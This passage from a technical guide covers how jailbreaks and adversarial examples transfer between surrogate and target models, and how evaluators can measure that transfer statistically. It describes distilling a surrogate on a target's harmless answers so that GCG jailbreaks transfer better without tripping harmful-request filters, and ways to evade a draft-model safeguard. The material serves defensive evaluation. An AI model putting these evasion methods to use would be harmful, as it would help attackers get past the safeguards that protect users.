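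The probe trained on Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.544 on Gemma-3-27B, barely better than guessing, while the probe trained on Gemma-3-27B scored 0.936 on Gemma-4-E4B. The models' relation can't explain that gap because it is the same in both directions, as with the one-way transfer between VGG and Inception image networks. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B, which is from a different family, scored 0.960 on Gemma-4-E4B, slightly above the 0.954 scored by Gemma-4-E4B's own probe.

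Some of the low scores may be due to differences in tokenization. The probe expects a fixed number of tokens in a fixed order, but models can split the same sentence differently. When the lengths didn't match, the researchers cut the extra values or filled the gaps with a constant. Models of the same generation usually split text the same way, which would give them an advantage unrelated to how they respond to attacks. Even so, an evaluator who writes "we used another Gemma" should at least specify the generation.

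### Training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers

In the abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), Angell and colleagues ask whether transfer might be "an artifact of model families" and argue that shared representations explain it. Their comparison of 20 models can't settle the question, for the reasons above. The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they made surrogates more similar to their targets and checked whether transfer improved.

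They did this by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. In each of three pairs, the surrogate and target came from different model families.

| Target | Surrogate | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

In terms of neighbour lists, the Gemma pair went from about 44 shared entries in 100 to about 59.

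The researchers trained each surrogate for one pass on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. They never sent the target a harmful request while training the surrogate.

Angell and colleagues then tested transfer in two ways. First, they took the jailbreaks from the fixed collection that were strong on the surrogate and measured how well these worked on the target. Average success rose during distillation for all three pairs at every strength threshold they tried, particularly the higher ones. Second, they built new GCG attacks on each surrogate before and after distillation. The attacks built afterwards always transferred better. They show both gains in charts but don't list the numbers, so it's hard to compare them with the leaks measured in other studies.

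An attacker with query access may therefore be able to make a relative of the target instead of finding one. Sending 52,000 queries is a lot, but they are all harmless, so a filter that looks for harmful requests wouldn't notice them. Going unnoticed matters to attackers because AI companies have emailed jailbreak researchers to ask what they are doing, as Angell mentioned in the talk. The attacker still queries the target while building the surrogate, so this isn't a no-query attack.

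### What else distillation might change

The experiment is a better test of cause than a correlation, but besides changing how similar the surrogate is to the target, distillation can also change which jailbreaks count as strong on the surrogate.

Suppose 100 jailbreaks are strong on the surrogate before distillation. Forty are general-purpose jailbreaks that work on the target 80% of the time, and the other 60 work on it only 20% of the time, so the average success rate on the target is 44%. If distillation makes the surrogate resist the other 60, only the general-purpose jailbreaks still count as strong, and the average rises to 80% even though the surrogate has learned nothing about this target.

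To show whether this happened, one could train a second surrogate from the same starting model in the same way, but on a different teacher's answers. The difference between the two surrogates' success rates on the original target would measure the leak. Angell and colleagues compare each distilled surrogate only with the same model before distillation.

The rise in similarity also needs to be checked on new prompts, because the 10,000 prompts used to measure it came from the same collection as the 52,000 training instructions, and the surrogate was probably trained on them. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. The researchers suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, but it could also mean that something other than similarity was driving the transfer.

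For the GCG test, the researchers used the "best checkpoint" from each distillation run but did not specify how they chose it. If they chose the checkpoint whose attacks worked best on the target, a real attacker would need to send the target harmful prompts to make the same choice.

A surrogate trained to copy the target might also pick up its unsafe behaviour. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of two teacher models by varying amounts, then trained students only on harmless data. When tested on 100 harmful prompts, the students showed some of the teachers' undesirable behaviour. With Llama 2 as the teacher, this happened only once the alteration passed a certain strength. If this also happens with ordinary targets, a developer can't prevent it just by removing harmful material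 from the model's answers.

Distilling one Llama into a smaller Llama barely changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues think this is because small models in a family have often already learned from the larger ones or from the same data. An attacker who starts with an unrelated model therefore has the most to gain from distillation. If distillation works as well as these three pairs suggest, hiding a model's family offers less protection against anyone who can collect tens of thousands of the model's answers.

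These results cover only text models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that each model converts images into its internal representation in its own way. For that reason, copying a target's written answers may not help much with image attacks.

### Small draft models as a warning system

Defenders can use transfer too. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a small one, a developer can run each incoming prompt on the small model first and check the response. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard this way in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

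The small model, called a draft model, writes 20 answers to the prompt. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, reads each answer alongside the prompt and labels the answer safe or unsafe. If more than 15% of the answers are labeled unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. The quality of the drafts doesn't matter because users don't see them.

The researchers tested jailbreaks written for Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. With OPT-125M as the draft model, the safeguard missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than LlamaGuard did when it read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but less than 8% for AutoDAN. The safeguard also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than LlamaGuard did when it read the large model's actual answer, but this figure varied so much between tests that the safeguard can't have been better every time.

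The method detected AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3-70B in less than a second, while LlamaGuard took 101.6 seconds when it had to wait for the full answer. Both methods correctly let through about 98% of harmless prompts.

The draft models didn't need to be related to the target. Cai and colleagues tried six small models, including a Llama and a Qwen that shared a name with one of the targets. Attacks transferred most often to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which belong to neither family. For some targets, up to 88% of GCG attacks carried over to these two. AutoDAN attacks carried over at most 53% of the time, and usually less than 20%.

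This may have little to do with shared weaknesses. OPT-125M is a plain text predictor from 2022 that never had refusal training, so it might write something harmful in response to a harmful request even without a jailbreak. The drafts would then expose the purpose that the jailbreak had disguised from the classifier. That would still make a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't be evidence that jailbreaks transfer. Cai and colleagues compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts, but they would also need to give the draft models the same harmful requests in plain language.

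An attacker who knows about the safeguard could look for a prompt that jailbreaks the large model but gets only safe answers from the draft model. Cai and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect it to be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, which complicates a search that uses both models' gradients. A draft model from the target's own generation would probably remove that obstacle, so an unrelated one may be safer. But different tokens wouldn't stop attacks that rewrite prompts without using gradients, so a developer should try some of those against both models together before relying on the safeguard.

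## Running the comparison and acting on the result

Few of the studies so far compared related and unrelated surrogates on equal terms, and none tested the model a particular developer is about to release. An evaluator who wants an answer for that model has to run the comparison. Much of the work comes before the first attack, because choices made after seeing the results can make a leak appear where none exists or hide a real one.

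### The test, step by step

1. Name the relation. "Same architecture, retrained from a new random start on the same data" is testable, while "same family" isn't.
2. Describe the attacker: what they know, what data they have and whether they can query the target.
3. Decide how small a leak would be too small to matter, and how to calculate the interval around the result.
4. Choose at least one related surrogate and several unrelated ones. They should handle ordinary inputs about equally well and differ, as far as possible, only in the relation under test.
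5. Fix the attack, the perturbation limit and the computing budget, and use the same ones for every surrogate.
6. Pick inputs that the target and all the surrogates handle correctly before the attack, as Wang and colleagues did. For a chat model, the equivalent is a harmful request that every model refuses. Without this step, an ordinary mistake by the target counts as a successful attack.
7. Run the no-query version first. Finish every attack, then submit each one to the target once. Run the query version separately, with the same query limit for every surrogate.
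8. Repeat with new random seeds and on more than one target. One extra target should be a relative of an unrelated surrogate, so that differences in the surrogates' general strength cancel out.
9. Report each surrogate's success rate, the smallest perturbations that fool the target, the number of queries and the result for every input.

The evaluator should also check that the test can detect a difference when there is one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that included some comparisons with no true difference and others with a known one. A leak test can include both kinds. If two copies of the unrelated surrogate are trained from different seeds, neither should consistently outperform the other. Attacks built on the target itself should do much better than those built on any surrogate. If they don't, the attack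 is probably too weak or has a bug, and a finding of no leak would mean very little.

### Stating what the attacker knows

A leak of 9 points for an attacker who has the target's training data may be much larger or smaller for one who has only photographs from the web. Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey by four assumptions, which make a good checklist for step 2.

| Assumption | Options |
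|---|---|
| Queries | None, or interactive |
| What the target returns | A label, scores for the likeliest labels, or scores for every label |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's | None, partial or complete |
| Amount of data | Too little to train a decent surrogate, or enough |

None of the 164 attacks involved the common attacker described earlier, who has plenty of data that only roughly resembles the target's. Only one explicitly addressed a target that returns scores for its most likely labels, although many commercial services do this. An evaluator who copies a published set-up will therefore often test an attacker with unusually good data.

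Unequal assumptions can also make one method look better than another. Square Attack, which searches for adversarial examples using queries alone, needed 2,317 queries on average. ODS-RGF, a newer attack that also uses four surrogates, needed 1,242. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. It first tried adversarial examples built on them and searched only when those failed. Its average fell to 117 queries, far fewer than ODS-RGF needed.

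### Giving every surrogate the same effort

Researchers usually give competing attacks the same number of steps, but steps can take longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues found that the attack MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better in equal time. Step times also differ when one surrogate is much larger than another. The simplest solution is to run every attack until further steps stop helping and report how long each took.

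It's hard to know when to stop an attack without looking at the target. In one test, attacks fooled the surrogate on nearly every image almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. In another, against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogate's loss kept increasing until the end. Choosing the stopping point from the target's results would count as using queries, so it's better to choose the number of steps using a third model unrelated to the target.

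For chat models, every surrogate's attack must also get the same number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and GCG 31%. The first method took the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one, so the two figures aren't comparable.

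Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests without a jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. An evaluator who allows repeated tries should therefore also test plain requests with the same number of tries, because much of the apparent success may come from the repetition rather than from either surrogate.

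### A leak of nine points

Suppose an evaluator retests the developer's image filter, which failed against seven in ten attacks, at a smaller perturbation limit, without queries, on 500 photographs. The related surrogate has the same design and training data as the filter but a different random initialization. The unrelated surrogate has a different design, the same training data and similar accuracy. Attacks built on the related surrogate succeed on 210 photographs, and attacks built on the unrelated one succeed on 165.

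| | Unrelated succeeds | Unrelated fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related succeeds | 115 | 95 | 210 |
| Related fails | 50 | 240 | 290 |
| Total | 165 | 335 | 500 |

The leak is 42% − 33%, or 9 points. Only the 145 photographs on which the surrogates had different results contribute to it. Score each photograph +1 if only the related surrogate's attack succeeds, −1 if only the unrelated one's does, and 0 otherwise. The leak is the average score, and its standard error is

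√[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

where b is the number of +1 scores, c the number of −1 scores and n the number of photographs. With b = 95, c = 50 and n = 500, the standard error is 2.37 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives ±4.7, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.3 to 13.7 points.

If the evaluator had kept only the two totals, the interval would have been ±6.0, and they would have needed about 820 photographs to match the precision of the paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever two models face the same questions, since it makes the comparison more precise without requiring more data. The paper also warns about questions that come in groups. If the 500 photographs were 100 scenes taken from five angles each, the evaluator should treat each scene as one unit, because five views of the same dog don't provide five independent results.

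### A leak of less than one point

Suppose the evaluator runs the same test on a second filter, and 22 photographs fool it only when the attack comes from the related surrogate, while 18 fool it only when the attack comes from the unrelated one. The leak is 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 3.3.

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no leak, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a difference that exists. Medical researchers have often mistaken such a result for evidence that two treatments are equivalent. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues checked 88 reports from the 1990s that concluded that two treatments were equivalent or investigated whether they were. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested only on a test that failed to find a difference.

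Equivalence testing avoids this problem by checking whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be negligible. One test checks whether the data are incompatible with a true difference above the margin, and the other checks for a difference that large in the opposite direction. If the data are incompatible with both, the researcher can call the two treatments equivalent for practical purposes.

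When testing for a leak, usually only the upper end of the interval matters, since a related surrogate that does worse than an unrelated one gives the attacker no advantage. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes the one-sided version, a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the upper end is below the margin.

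Suppose the evaluator chose a margin of 3 points and a 95% interval before the test. The interval's upper end is 3.3 points, which exceeds the margin, so the result is inconclusive. It shows neither that there is a leak nor that any leak is negligible.

The result here depends on which interval the evaluator uses. Two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, which runs from −1.3 to 2.9 and would pass. Axelsson notes that the European Medicines Agency has argued for using only 95% intervals. The stricter rule also makes sense for security, because wrongly concluding that there is no leak could leave a weakness in place. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data.

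With a 95% interval and a margin of 3 points, the possible results look like this:

| Interval for the leak, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 4.3 to 13.7 | There is a leak, and it is large enough to matter |
| 1.0 to 5.0 | There is a leak, but it may be negligible |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | There is a leak, and it is negligible |
| −2.0 to 2.0 | Any leak is negligible |
| −1.7 to 3.3 | Inconclusive |

More photographs could settle the inconclusive case. Axelsson reports a common recommendation that such tests should have a 90% chance of success if the treatments are equivalent. The surrogates' results differed on 8% of photographs here. At that rate, the evaluator would need about 930 photographs if there were no leak, and about 1,740 if the true leak were 0.8 points, because the truth would be closer to the margin.

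The standard error formula is only approximate, and *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes better options for paired results. One of them, Tango's method, moves the upper end of the confidence interval from 3.3 to 3.4 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Tomek and colleagues suggest setting the margin by asking what size of difference would change a decision, because statistics alone can't determine it. If a spam filter faces 10,000 attacks a day, a 3-percentage-point increase in attack success lets up to 300 more messages through each day, which might be tolerable for advertising but not for attempts to steal passwords.

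### Errors that change the answer

Success rates near 0% or 100% make a leak hard to detect, as in the GREATER experiment. This problem shows up as nearly equal scores for the two surrogates and few inputs on which their results differ. A lower perturbation limit, a targeted attack or a more robust target usually helps. Suya and colleagues found that the best and worst attacks differed by up to 30 points against an adversarially trained target.

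An "unrelated" surrogate may share more with the target than the evaluator realises, as Vicuna does with Llama 2, and this makes the leak look smaller than it is. The first defence is to check where each surrogate's weights and training data came from. If one supposedly unrelated surrogate does much better than the others on this target but not on other targets, it may be related to the target.

A weak comparison model, such as AlexNet in the tests on ResNet-18, has the opposite effect. A weak surrogate will do badly against every target, including models from its own family, which is one reason for the extra target in step 8.

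Tuning the attack on the target can distort the measured leak in either direction. If the evaluator tunes only the related surrogate's attack, the leak will look too large. If they tune both, feedback from the target may make up for what the unrelated surrogate lacks, and the leak will look too small. If success falls sharply when the evaluator applies the same settings to fresh inputs and a new target of the same kind, that suggests the attack was tuned to the original target.

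A single seed can mislead even when the interval looks narrow. Suppose the evaluator trains five pairs of surrogates for the first filter and measures leaks of 9, 2, 14, 5 and 10 points. The average is 8, and the 95% interval based on the spread between pairs is about 2 to 14, so the leak could still be below 3 points. The first pair alone gave an interval of 4.3 to 13.7, which seemed to rule that out.

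Even the wider interval omits the noise from the choice of photographs, because all five pairs attacked the same 500. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise between runs, and points out that repeating a test on the same questions measures only the second. To include both sources, the evaluator can repeatedly draw random samples of the photographs and of the surrogate pairs, with replacement, and recalculate the average leak each time. With only five pairs, the resulting interval will still be somewhat too narrow.

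When another language model judges the attacks, its mistakes can make a leak appear where there is none. Suppose attacks from both surrogates actually succeed half the time. On answers to the first surrogate's attacks, the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. On answers to the second surrogate's attacks, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The evaluator would see a 14-point difference that looks like a leak, even though the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases.

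Chouldechova and colleagues use the same error rates to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. They also warn that attacks with strings of nonsense characters may produce confused answers that judges mistake for successes. Evaluators should check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each surrogate.

### When to test with the public base model

A developer who fine-tunes a public model should always include that model among the surrogates. Anyone can download it, and in the jailbreak experiments by Tan and colleagues, prompts built on a target's own base did about 12 points better than prompts built on an unrelated pair. This applies even if the developer hasn't announced the base, since outsiders can guess it.

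The same advice applies to defences added to an existing model. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the original, undefended model and testing the resulting adversarial examples on the defended one. They add that examples that fool several surrogates tend to transfer better, so the undefended model shouldn't be the only surrogate.

If attacks from the base rarely succeed, the target may still be unsafe, because the defence may only have moved the weaknesses. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* gives the example of PixelDefend, an image-cleaning defence that kept 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation. Stronger attacks reduced this to less than 10%.

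### When hiding the family adds little

In the first example, an attacker who knows the filter's family succeeds 42% of the time, and one who uses the unrelated surrogate succeeds 33% of the time. Hiding the family would lower the success rate by the full 9 points only if attackers never guessed it. If one attacker in three guesses correctly, the average success rate is 36%, a reduction of 6 points.

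A second attempt could cancel the benefit of knowing the target's family. At least one of the two surrogates' attacks worked on 260 of the 500 photographs. An attacker who doesn't know the family but can submit both versions of each photograph therefore succeeds 52% of the time, more often than one who knows the family but has only one try. Limiting attempts would protect this filter more than keeping the family secret.

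Keeping the model family secret also does little when the upper end of the leak's interval is below the margin, or when attackers can use queries to identify the architecture or train a copy of the target. It also prevents outside reviewers from choosing a related surrogate, because they don't know the family. Secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile when the leak is large, the design is unusual and attackers get only one try.

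### When varied defences help more

Suppose a developer has two defences and picks one at random for each input. An attack prepared for either defence beats that one 60% of the time and the other only 10% of the time. The attack then succeeds 35% of the time on average, even if the developer publishes both designs. If it beats the other defence 50% of the time, the average is 55%, so switching lowers the attack's success rate by only five percentage points.

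Using different kinds of defence is therefore better than keeping a defence secret when attacks rarely carry over from one defence to the other. Fenaux and colleagues found that secrecy helped by about one point at most. They suspect that mixing different kinds of defence would help much more, but they didn't test it.

Defences that work differently can still share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues call for "vulnerability diversity", and their image-cleaning experiments show why a developer has to measure it. Attacks built with two simple filters averaged 41% and 45% success across nine systems, about half the rate of attacks built with the diffusion-based cleaner. A developer who tested only the simple filters would have greatly overestimated how varied the defences were.

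The developer should also build a single attack against both defences. If it beats each of them 45% of the time, the attacker's success rate under random switching is 45%, not 35%.
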